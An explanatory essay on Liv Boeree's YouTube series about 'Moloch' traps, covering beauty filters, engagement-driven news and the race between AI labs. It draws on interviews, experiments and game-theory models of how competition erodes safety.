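# Liv Boeree's YouTube series on Moloch and races to the bottom

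## What the series is and what "Moloch" means

Liv Boeree's Moloch series is three YouTube videos, released between 2021 and 2023, about incentives that push competitors into choices that harm them all. Boeree calls these incentives "Moloch", a name she took from the blogger Scott Alexander. She applies the idea first to photo filters, then to news and social media, and finally to the race between companies to build artificial intelligence.

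Boeree was born in England in 1984 and earned a degree in physics with astrophysics. She then became a professional poker player, winning a European Poker Tour main event in 2010 and a World Series of Poker bracelet in 2017. In 2014 she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, a charity fundraiser with roots in the poker world. She left professional poker in 2019 to work on catastrophic risks, especially those from AI. On her website's *About Me* page, she describes her current work as "hunting Moloch".

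### The three videos

The first video is "Moloch: The Beauty Wars", on the filters that retouch faces on Instagram. Boeree probably released it in the late summer or autumn of 2021, since she said on Lex Fridman's podcast of 24 August 2022 that it was nearly a year old. She also said that the series had been driving her insane for a year and a half, and that she hoped to finish a second film, "The Attention Wars", within about a month. That was apparently the working title of "Moloch: The Media Wars", which has the same subject and was out by March 2023.

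The third part has a different format. *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* (Boeree, 2023) is a 91-minute conversation between Boeree and Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, a research organisation that studies global catastrophic risks and how the public makes sense of them. The video's description placed it in a series on game theory, civilisational risk and Moloch, and linked to the two earlier films.

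All three have since gone by other titles. The conversation with Schmachtenberger became *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023) on Win-Win with Liv Boeree, where it keeps its original date. The show notes to *LIV BOEREE*, an interview on another podcast, give other titles for the first two.

| Original title | Later titles | Released | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moloch: The Beauty Wars | The Moloch Trap of AI Beauty Filters; Why Instagram Filters Are Destroying Us | Second half of 2021 | Film presented by Boeree |
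| Moloch: The Media Wars | Is the Media Moloch Driving Us Mad? | Between late August 2022 and March 2023 | Film presented by Boeree |
| Misalignment, AI & Moloch | Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism | 30 March 2023 | Conversation, 91 minutes |

Boeree told Fridman that the series would end by presenting Moloch's opposite, a character she had named WinWin. The viewing list that Win-Win with Liv Boeree gives beneath the third video includes no such film. It lists the two earlier films, a TED talk on Moloch and AI, and the Win-Win podcast. The new description counts the Schmachtenberger conversation as the podcast's first episode. The podcast seems to have replaced the closing film.

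Boeree has discussed the arguments of the first two films at length in interviews, and the account below relies on those interviews rather than on transcripts of the films.

### From a god to a pattern

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch (or Molech) is a god to whom worshippers give their children, a practice that Leviticus forbids. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Boeree describes a cult so obsessed with war that its members sacrificed what they loved most in return for military power. Leviticus mentions no such bargain, and Boeree acknowledged on Fridman's podcast that nobody knows whether the cult existed. But she needs the bargain because it makes the sacrifice a trade, in which people give up something they value for an advantage over their rivals.

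She traces the name through two modern works. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the hero goes from a gleaming city down to the machinery beneath it and has a vision of one great machine as Moloch, devouring the workers who run it. In the poem "Howl" (1956, though Boeree puts it in the 1960s), Allen Ginsberg gives the name Moloch to whatever is destroying the people he loves. As she says, many readers take him to mean capitalism.

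Alexander took the poem as the starting point for "Meditations on Moloch", a long essay he published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. Boeree has said it may be her favourite piece of writing of all time. Alexander interpreted Ginsberg's Moloch as a pattern that recurs wherever rivals compete hard for one thing. Eventually one of them finds that they can get more of it by sacrificing something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead, and the others must copy them or drop out. Once everyone has done so, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have lost what they sacrificed. Alexander found the pattern in arms races, overpopulation, business and politics, and he doubted that ordinary cooperation could hold it off for ever. He hoped that a superintelligent AI that shared human values would become a single power strong enough to overrule the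 competition.

Boeree kept the pattern, the name and several of the examples, but she is much warier of the single power. She told Fridman that a ruler with a view of the whole could force everyone to coordinate but could also become a tyrant, while a society with no centre might be unable to coordinate even in a pandemic. She told Greenberg that the most robust arrangement would probably have both centralised and decentralised coordination.

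She also changed the definition. In another podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she credits Alexander with describing Moloch as the god of multipolar traps, situations in which many players are stuck with a result that none of them wants. She has "rebranded" these as Moloch traps. She says they all involve competition that produces negative externalities, meaning harm to people other than those who cause it. Alexander's essay emphasizes the competitors' own losses, but Boeree's definition also includes harm to bystanders.

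### The prisoner's dilemma, with two players and with many

Boeree calls the prisoner's dilemma the simplest form of a Moloch trap. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and press each to inform on the other. Suppose each serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both talk. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Talking shortens a suspect's sentence whether the other stays silent (no prison instead of one year) or talks (two years instead of three). So both talk and serve two years each, when they would have served one if both had stayed silent.

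Neither has made a mistake. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own move, but it is worse for both than if they had both stayed silent. Boeree specifies that they play only once. If the same two people expect to meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's betrayal next time, and silence may become the sensible choice.

The traps that interest her have many players. Her usual example, which Alexander also uses, is a lake full of fish farms. In his version, a thousand farms would each earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, so if all thousand pollute, they earn nothing. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If all the farmers run one, each earns $700.

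If one farmer switches off the filter, that farmer saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water, for an income of $999, while everyone else's income falls to $699. Each farmer gains $299 by switching off, however many others are polluting, because the neighbours bear most of the damage. If they all act in their own interest, the lake ends up as polluted as it was at the start and every farm is back to earning nothing.

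Boeree illustrates the same thing with a stadium where everyone is sitting and can see. Someone near the front stands up to get a better view, so the people behind have to stand to see anything, and this spreads until the whole crowd is standing, with the same view as before and tired legs. The stadium is too noisy for people to agree to sit down together. Someone looking from above could see that everyone would be better off sitting and order them to sit, but no spectator can bring this about alone, because whoever sits first sees only backs.

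The image is easy to remember, though it is not quite the fish farm. A farmer gains by polluting even when all the others keep their filters on. A spectator in a sloping stand can already see perfectly well, and may have no wish to stand unless the people in front do. For a crowd like that, sitting is as stable as standing, and the trouble is only that one impatient person can tip it from the first state into the second. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Its players need confidence that the others will do their part, whereas the farmers need inspections and fines, because each of them would be tempted to cheat on an agreement that everybody else was keeping. (The front row is an exception in any case: those people keep their view whatever happens behind them.)

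Boeree calls both kinds "Moloch", along with arms races and the tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a resource they share. This does little harm when the aim is to recognise that a group is stuck, but the difference between the kinds matters a good deal when deciding how to free it.

### Healthy and unhealthy competition

Boeree calls competition neutral in itself and, by and large, a force for progress. Companies that compete on quality give customers better products. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, rival teams raced to find the Higgs boson and then checked each other's results. The Olympic Games have a fixed number of medals, so one athlete's win is another's loss, yet much of the world enjoys watching.

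Boeree told Clearer Thinking that she judges a competition by its alignment. It is healthy if what earns each player a reward is also good for the whole, and unhealthy if players are rewarded for things that damage the whole. The test applies to the rules and prizes, not to the competitors' characters, and a single event can pass in one respect and fail in another. Greenberg brought up doping in sport. Nearly all athletes would be better off if none took drugs, but a medal is worth so much that some will. Boeree agreed that this was a very good example of a trap inside a healthy competition.

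She also explained how suspicion alone can lead runners to dope. If a runner thinks each of 30 opponents has only a 5% chance of being doped, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is cheating is about 79%. The runner can then reason that the race is already unfair and that doping merely evens it up. Boeree concludes that Moloch traps are most likely where players know little about each other, the prizes are large, the penalties are small, and no body has oversight. Having more players makes the problem worse because they are harder to coordinate. As a further remedy, Greenberg suggested giving the teams some way to prove in advance that they will stay clean.

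The phrase "good for the whole" makes the test hard to apply. Boeree concedes that it calls for moral philosophy and that any measurement would be speculative, but she believes most people can tell a competition with good results from one with bad results. That is plausible for doping or a poisoned lake. It is less help where people disagree about the result, or where a competition enriches some and hurts others. She also told Fridman that Moloch is negative by definition, and told Greenberg that a ruthless struggle for power which ended in a benevolent one-party state would technically not count as Molochian, because the end state would be desirable. On that reading, one cannot always identify a Moloch trap from the incentives without knowing the outcome.

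Boeree often describes the same contrast as positive-sum versus negative-sum, knowingly using the terms differently from game theorists. In game theory, the "sum" is the total of the players' own gains and losses, so chess is zero-sum because one player wins what the other loses. Boeree also counts effects outside the game. In her sense, a chess match can be positive-sum because the players may learn something or become friends, while a contest that leaves the world poorer is negative-sum whatever the score. She told Hear This Idea that she prefers "healthy" and "unhealthy", partly because those words don't anger game theorists. Her interviewer gave a better reason, which is that a game can offer large gains from cooperation and still end badly if players have incentives to defect early, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

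### A villain without malice

A Moloch trap can occur without anyone wanting the outcome. Boeree's examples are mostly people with ordinary motives, such as a cattle farmer at the edge of the Amazon who doesn't want the forest gone but expects the farmer down the road to clear the land anyway. When Greenberg suggested that even a group of altruists could end up doing great harm, Boeree agreed that they could in certain situations, and pointed to the Cold War. A government that has ten nuclear weapons and faces a rival with a hundred may build more purely to protect its citizens. Both excluded a serial killer who enjoys hurting people from the idea. Boeree had told Fridman that it also excludes an asteroid strike, because no competition is involved.

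Someone has to make the first harmful move, though, and Boeree thinks this often takes a few people self-interested enough to do what the rest would rather avoid. The rest then have a reason to follow, whatever their character. Selfishness may therefore help explain how a trap begins. Decent people stay in it because of the incentives, so replacing the people at the top of a company or government would leave their successors with the same choices.

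Boeree names the problem after a demon, though she says she does not believe Moloch is real or has any agency. She calls it a "blind, dumb collection of economic forces". She told Hear This Idea that people remember things through stories and like stories to have a bad guy. "Coordination problem" and "social dilemma" are accurate terms but give a listener nothing to picture, whereas a monster can serve as what she called, borrowing from video games, the end boss. Her interviewer immediately pointed out that this beast has no head to cut off. Boeree also hopes that a common enemy will keep people from treating one another as the enemy, though whether one name can cover so many different problems is open to dispute.

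## Beauty filters and the news as contests for attention

Boeree began the series with photo filters because they were a small subject and she had been tempted to use them. She was trying to build a following on Instagram, where attractive pictures got more likes, which brought more followers. She could see how good the app's free filters made her look, and she assumed the women she was competing with already used them.

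"The Beauty Wars" argues that a filtered picture wins likes, so other people who want a following filter theirs too. As filtered faces fill the feed, viewers' idea of a normal face changes, and people who once used filters to get ahead now need them just to keep up. Salvo's *From Pokémon to Beauty Filters*, an article that retells the argument, emphasizes this shift, which gives everyone a new reason to compete. Filters also harm their users privately. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that she would filter a photo she really liked, then look back at the original and no longer like it. She thinks most women would have refused to start if they had seen where it led, but once a few had begun, it was hard for anyone else to hold out.

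Better technology restarts the process, and Boeree calls the filters "beauty weapons". In early 2023 TikTok users began trying one named Bold Glamour. Earlier filters tended to slip when a hand passed in front of the face. Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune that this one stayed in place, and that its realism horrified many of the people who tried it. Griffin (2023), in *TikTok's Confidence-Destroying Bold Glamour Filter is the Logical Product of Platforms Built*, describes a woman who predicts on camera that her confidence is about to drop, switches the filter off and flinches at her own face. Her reaction illustrates what Boeree noticed in herself, though the woman was performing for an audience.

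The writer Freya India describes the same pressure in cosmetic procedures. Young women have their lips, nose and brow altered one after another until they all have the same "Instagram Face", and some influencers are now dissolving their fillers and regretting the surgery. These are anecdotes too, but the reversals suggest that some people do escape this pressure.

### The filter trap in numbers

A made-up scoring rule, which is not Boeree's, shows what it takes for filters to become a trap. Each user either filters (1) or doesn't (0), and her payoff is:

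3 × (own filter use − average use) − own use

Using a beauty filter affects how much attention a woman gets, which depends on how she looks compared with everyone else. It also harms her, either by making her less honest or by changing how she feels about her own face. So many people post photos that one person's choice barely changes the average.

| | Nobody else filters | Everyone else filters |
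|---|---|---|
| She does not filter | 0 | −3 |
| She filters | 2 | −1 |

Filtering leaves her 2 points better off in both columns, so everyone filters and gets −1, though everyone would get 0 if nobody filtered. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If a stronger filter arrives that counts as 2 units of use, the first person to switch gains another 2 points, the rest follow, and everyone ends up at −2.

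The result holds only if people care more about attention than about the downsides of using a filter. If the 3 in the formula were less than 1, nobody would use one. So the trap catches people who badly want followers, and someone who posts holiday pictures for her family may never fall into it.

Boeree herself escaped the trap, and she told Clearer Thinking that she eventually gained followers by making a point of refusing filters. She concluded that some traps are stronger than others, because a government in a nuclear arms race can't freely opt out, while an Instagram user can. In the example, any reward above 2 for refusing makes refusal the better choice in both columns, which removes the trap.

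However, her reward may have depended on being unusual. Suppose that refusing earns 4 points multiplied by the share of people who filter. Refusing earns more than filtering when over half the crowd filters, and less when under half does, so the crowd would settle at about half and half. Boeree also already had an audience and a film to make on the subject, and most users have neither. Refusing is less risky when a plain photo is useful in itself. A hair stylist told Communications of the ACM that she leaves filters off pictures of her clients because using them would be cheating, and because she wants new customers to know what to expect.

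### What experiments show about filters and platforms

There is good evidence that beauty filters improve how others see the people who use them. In *What Is Beautiful Is Still Good*, Gulati, Martínez-García and colleagues (2024) had 2,748 people rate photographs of 462 faces, with and without a beauty filter. Raters judged the same people more attractive, intelligent and trustworthy with the filter. The study measured ratings rather than likes, but it supports Boeree's starting point that a filter gives its user an advantage.

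*Digitally Curated Beauty* (Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz, 2025) compared people who tried a slimming filter on themselves with people who watched someone else use one and people who tried a filter that only adjusted colours. Those who had seen themselves slimmed tended to compare themselves with the slimmer image, and that comparison was associated with a stronger wish to lose weight. Boeree felt something similar when she looked back at her original photo, though the study concerned bodies more than faces and a single session rather than years of use. Neither experiment tests whether people use filters because others do.

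The best test of that kind of pressure concerns the platforms themselves. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked whether people use TikTok and Instagram while wishing the apps did not exist. They ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students between July and September 2023. Each student named the payment she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks. The researchers would then draw a random offer and make it only if her answers implied she would accept, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

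The researchers asked the question in three ways. In the first, the student would leave alone. In the second, she would leave knowing that the researchers had asked the other participants at her university to leave too, in exchange for money. In the third, she valued a deactivation that covered all the participants there, including her.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
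|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leaving when fellow students have an offer to leave too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

So the average user would want to be paid to quit the app alone but would pay to have everyone quit. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app on campus at all. The economists attribute the gap between the two valuations to the cost of being the only person left out. By their definitions, this cost equals the gap, which is about $79 for TikTok and $53 for Instagram over four weeks. It corresponds to the −3 in the filter example.

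The middle row helps distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. If students had stayed only because their friends did, an offer to those friends should have removed most of their reason to stay, but they still wanted $39 and $37 to leave. This isn't conclusive, because some friends would presumably have turned the offer down, but it suggests that reassurance alone would not get everyone to leave the apps.

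Bursztyn and colleagues also used the same design to study map apps, where missing out should matter less. Students placed a clearly positive value on map apps even if everyone would give them up together, so the result for TikTok and Instagram is unlikely to come from how the researchers asked the question. People who wished TikTok and Instagram didn't exist were also asked why they kept using them, and the most common answer was fear of missing out.

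The study has limitations. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to join the deactivation study, and they may differ from the rest. The mass deactivation would go ahead only if the team recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. The team's later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, well below the 60% who would give up money to have it removed from campus. Among Instagram users, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

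The study supports Boeree's general argument that people can freely choose something and still be worse off because it exists, but it doesn't show that beauty filters work this way.

### The news as the same contest

"The Media Wars" applies the argument to anyone who needs an audience. Boeree told Fridman that everyone in the media was chasing engagement to win a share of the public's attention. A few large companies used to dominate the news. The internet let anyone publish, which she thinks is wonderful in some ways, but also gave every outlet far more rivals. Newspapers and influencers now compete for clicks with headlines that inflame people or flatter what they already believe. The platforms compete for the hours people spend on their phones.

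Boeree thinks anger has an advantage in this contest, and wrote in a tweet that "the machine has learned to feed off rage". She argues that people who feel disgusted or afraid tend to turn away, while angry people comment and share. Even a harmless topic can then become a quarrel between two camps, because quarrels hold attention. Drawing on Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the industry, she adds that Twitter's algorithm spreads the angriest posts and that journalists who spend their days on Twitter take their stories from them, so the quarrel reaches millions of people who never use the site.

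Boeree doesn't think the founders of these companies meant any of this to happen. They had investors to please and bills to pay, and little time to work out what their algorithms would do to society. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked its internal research, gave a similar account in a talk reported in *Age of the machines* (Jarvis, 2022). She said Facebook had not set out to give extreme ideas the most reach, but got there through many separate business decisions.

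### How well does anger spread?

Outlets do have a reason to be negative. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used records from Upworthy, a site that tested different headlines for the same story on randomly chosen readers between 2013 and 2015. The data covered about 105,000 headline versions and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it. The data are old and come from one site, but random assignment makes it fairly clear that the wording caused the difference in click rates.

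Words expressing anger, however, made no measurable difference to clicks. Words expressing sadness raised clicks a little and, as Boeree would expect, words expressing fear lowered them.

Readers share angrier articles more often. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2012) analysed nearly 7,000 New York Times articles to see which made the paper's most-emailed list. An article one standard deviation angrier than average had about 34% better odds of making the list, and one that was more awe-inspiring by the same margin had about 30% better odds. Sadder articles had worse odds. More anxious articles had better odds, which doesn't fit Boeree's view that frightened people disengage.

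Boeree told Fridman that "virality is Moloch", which can't be right as a general rule if awe spreads nearly as well as rage. When Fridman objected, she retreated to the more defensible claim that virality tends towards Moloch as platforms are now set up. She agreed that good things sometimes go viral and suggested that researchers study how.

That narrower claim has some support. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* describes how Facebook's ranking system favoured posts that drew emoji reactions, especially the angry face, because those posts kept people engaged. Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

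The evidence conflicts on whether such feeds make people more hostile. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this without the platform's cooperation in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025). During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in these feelings nationwide.

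An earlier and much larger experiment found no measurable effect on users' hostility to the other party. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. But the switch changed many things at once, whereas the X experiment changed only one, and users saw more political and untrustworthy material than before. Together, the experiments suggest that hostile posts do some harm and that dropping the algorithm is a poor way to get rid of them. Neither tests Boeree's claim that competition for engagement has made news coverage itself more divisive.

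### Squeezing everything into one number

Boeree told Fridman that a race to the bottom is guaranteed when huge numbers of people compete and the designers reduce something complicated to a small metric such as likes or retweets. A share counts the same whether the story taught the reader something or only made them angry. Anyone who works to raise the count will drift towards whatever raises it with the least effort.

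She told Clearer Thinking that profit does the same to companies. She likes capitalism and thinks it has created more prosperity than any other system, but she says it has a "fatal flaw" because it reduces everything to one measure. That measure leaves out information, including the damage done to people's minds and to public debate, so a company can grow richer while its users become addicted and misinformed. She wants companies to pay for that damage, much as a polluter might have to pay for dirtying a river.

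"Guaranteed" is too strong, as Boeree's own example of healthy competition shows. An Olympic sprint is decided by the runner's time, which captures nearly everything a sprint is meant to test. The number of comments under a news story, however, is a poor measure of whether the story informed anyone. The harm comes from what a metric leaves out, rather than from having a metric at all, and it gets worse the harder people compete on that metric.

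This makes the problem look easier to solve. Greenberg suggested that platforms ask perhaps one user in a thousand how they felt about the last three minutes, and use the answers alongside time spent. Boeree recognised the gap between time spent and satisfaction from her own experience. While scrolling she would probably say she was having a good time, but afterwards she regrets losing two hours to cat videos. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The platform's algorithm amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other side, yet users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them.

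### Subscriptions and the problem of going first

If advertising ties a site's income to engagement, one answer is to charge for subscriptions instead. Boeree points out that a site funded by advertising earns money each time it shows someone an advert, which gives it a reason to keep people refreshing the page. A subscriber pays the same whether she visits once a month or 500 times. Boeree traces the problem to the early internet, whose builders wanted everything to be free but still had to pay their bills, so they sold their users' attention to advertisers.

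The argument is sound but limited. Subscription companies aren't paid per visit, but someone who rarely opens an app is likely to cancel, so the company still has a reason, though a weaker one, to make using the app a habit. A newspaper can also keep its subscribers by feeding their anger at the other side. Boeree offers subscriptions only as one way to reduce the problem and says there is no clean solution.

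The harder problem is getting any platform to change first. Greenberg asked Boeree whether a platform that stopped maximising time on the site would lose its users to those that didn't. She agreed that this was part of the problem, and said that one would have to redesign the whole game, including the older media that compete for the same hours. She later raised the same objection to his idea of surveying users, but hoped that enough people now know social media is bad for them that they might reward a company that took the risk. Greenberg offered Apple's stand on privacy as a partial precedent, though he noted that Apple has less to lose from protecting privacy than its competitors do.

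The evidence mostly favours the objection. When Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, those users spent substantially less time on the apps. A review by the Integrity Institute, summarised by the Shorenstein Center, found that ranking by engagement helps platforms keep their users, even though the posts that draw the most engagement are often of low quality. Many of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied already wished TikTok and Instagram would go away but kept using them because everyone else did, so knowing about the problem is not enough for them. The economists have more confidence in rules against design features that make people afraid of being left out, which would apply to every platform at once.

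## The AI race as a Moloch trap

"Misalignment, AI & Moloch" moves from competition for attention to competition in general. According to Boeree's chapter list, she and Schmachtenberger start discussing what drives AI developers 58 minutes in. They spend much of that time on the economy, because Schmachtenberger's main claim is that AI will speed up a system that was already doing serious damage.

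### An economy compared to a misaligned AI

Schmachtenberger calls the present a "meta-crisis", a time when the world faces more kinds of global catastrophe and each is becoming more likely. *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, an anonymous summary with timed quotations, gives his reasons. Nuclear weapons were the first technology that could destroy civilisation quickly. The great powers avoided nuclear war after 1945, but the interconnected world economy that grew up then is fragile, and its growth is exceeding what the planet can sustain. Dangerous technologies have also spread to many more groups, which are harder to keep in check than two superpowers were.

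Competition makes this hard to stop. A country that pays to cut its pollution may grow more slowly than one that leaves others to deal with the damage, so each country puts growth first.

Schmachtenberger then compares capitalism to a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that follows its instruction to make paperclips until it has turned everything else into them. In his comparison, capital takes the place of the paperclips, and the economy converts labour, ideas and natural resources into it. Nobody is in charge of the process, which uses the intelligence of everyone who works, invents or invests for a return.

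Comparing the economy to a paperclip maximiser helps explain how clever people can together produce something none of them would choose, but it makes the economy look harder to restrain than it is. A paperclip maximiser would block any ban on paperclips, whereas societies have imposed limits on valuable technologies. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists several that were held back over safety or ethics despite their apparent value, including human cloning, nuclear energy and genetically modified food. She suspects economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

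AI matters in Schmachtenberger's account because it can improve nearly every other technology. He calls it "omni-use" because people will apply it to whatever they have the means and incentive to do. An oil company can use it to find oil as readily as a hospital can use it to find tumours. AI can therefore cause harm before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Today's systems can already speed up existing industries and their pollution, and they are hard to regulate because even their makers can't fully see how they work.

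He expects the present course to end either in catastrophe or in a dystopia where governments prevent catastrophe through surveillance and force. He wants a "third attractor", an outcome with enough coordination to control the risks and enough checks and balances to control the coordinators. The steps proposed in the conversation are for technologists to study risks as seriously as opportunities, for companies to aim at more than short-term profit, and for countries to cooperate. These aims are reasonable, but they don't include a way to get competitors to go along with them.

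### Why safety loses out to speed

In *LIV BOEREE*, her January 2024 interview with the physician Eric Topol, Boeree said she would welcome more competition in AI if it were trivially easy to align powerful AI with what is best in humanity, because competition would get everyone there sooner. But she had not yet seen a compelling argument that the current path was good enough, and she said that when the direction is wrong, "the last thing you want is more speed". Her case therefore depends on alignment being difficult, and game theory can't establish whether it is.

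If building AI safely is difficult, a lab head who wants to do it is caught in a trap, because testing takes time and a less careful rival may release a powerful system first. So the lab goes faster and cuts back on safety checks and evaluations, which Boeree calls "the slow boring stuff". Its rivals notice and do the same. The labs may end up in the same order as before, as the users of beauty filters did, but with less testing behind every product.

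She also worries about the attitudes of some leaders. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". This reminded Boeree of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning to go after other poker players' money. That attitude suits poker, which has clear limits, willing players and little harm to outsiders. She finds it alarming in people building something they might not be able to control. But she told Topol that even perfectly enlightened leaders would face the same dilemma.

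### The TED talk and the race to the top

Boeree condensed the series for a wider audience in a talk at TED's AI conference in October 2023. TED released the video, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI* (Boeree, 2023), on 9 November. According to Video Highlight's point-by-point summary, also titled *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, she discusses filters and clickbait, then plastic waste and deforestation, and then AI companies competing for computing power, funding and staff.

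The talk is more specific about remedies than the conversation with Schmachtenberger. Boeree points out that countries have escaped such traps before by coordinating to protect the ozone layer and reduce their nuclear weapons. She thinks smart regulation may help with AI too, but that the people running the labs have the most influence. She asks leaders to risk losing for everyone's sake, rather than sacrifice what matters in order to win, as Moloch's players do. Companies could turn the race to the bottom into a race to the top by competing to have the best security or do the most alignment research.

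She credited a few labs with making a start. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to alignment, and Anthropic had published a "responsible scaling policy", which made training stronger models conditional on better safety measures. She also cautioned, as Topol recalled in their interview, that these were only words so far.

Boeree asked for feedback on the talk on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A commenter who works on alignment and game theory approved of nearly all of it but found the appeal to leaders speculative, because a chief executive who refuses to compete may lose the job. The commenter thought that leaders' freedom to stop competing, and what they would lose by stopping, mattered more.

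The objection is strong because it follows from Boeree's own view that incentives keep decent people in a trap. A race to the top needs someone to reward the winner. Car makers, one of her examples of healthy competition, can sell safety because it protects the buyer in a crash. An AI disaster could hurt millions of people who never bought anything from the company that caused it, so customers alone are unlikely to pay for enough safety.

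### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written ten years before the talk, models much the same argument mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

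A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The teams then all choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, and it has now made that victory riskier, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at:

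s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, everyone chooses complete safety. The table shows the model's results for e = 1 and μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone knows every team's | 42% | 67% |

The inputs are made up, so these percentages are not forecasts. They do support Boeree's point that more players make a trap worse, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against a large field. Less hostility also lowers the risk. With e at 0.5, the figures for five teams fall to 20%, 44% and 45%.

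Surprisingly, disaster is least likely when nobody knows anything about capabilities, because a team that finds a rival close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. This is hard to reconcile with Boeree's claim to Clearer Thinking that traps are most likely where players know little about each other.

However, the two claims are partly about different things. Boeree's example was a runner who doesn't know whether the others are doping. In the model, each team can work out how careful its rivals will be and is unsure only how capable they are. A lab might well be reassured to learn that a competitor runs its safety tests, but alarmed to learn that the competitor's next model is nearly as good as its own.

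The finding also depends on how much a small lead is worth. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the highest score always wins, even by a narrow margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) covers races in which a small lead may only improve the odds of winning. The three researchers found that making capabilities public is then usually safer than leaving each competitor to know only its own, because competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less. Making capabilities public is more dangerous only when a small lead is nearly decisive.

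Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the 2013 model to test a way to reduce the advantage of winning the race. Under a Windfall Clause, AI companies promise to give away a share of any extremely large profits. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose five companies each pledge half of such profits to causes they mostly approve of, so that each considers a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56. With μ still at 2 and all capabilities public, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to about 49%.

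The pledge can be written to bind nobody until every competitor has signed, so no company has to put itself at a disadvantage by going first. This partly gives leaders the freedom that the EA Forum commenter asked for, but they still have to trust that a company with enormous new power would keep its promise.

### When racing doesn't pay

In the 2013 model somebody always builds the AI. Grace asks whether a selfish player would want to build it at all, given that the builder suffers the disaster along with everyone else. In one of her examples, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players 10 and leaves nothing to take. One player's average payoffs are:

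| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player's best choice is to do whatever the rival does. This is an assurance game, like the stadium crowd, and neither player gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. If the risk of disaster were very low, building would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Building would never be the better choice if disaster were certain.

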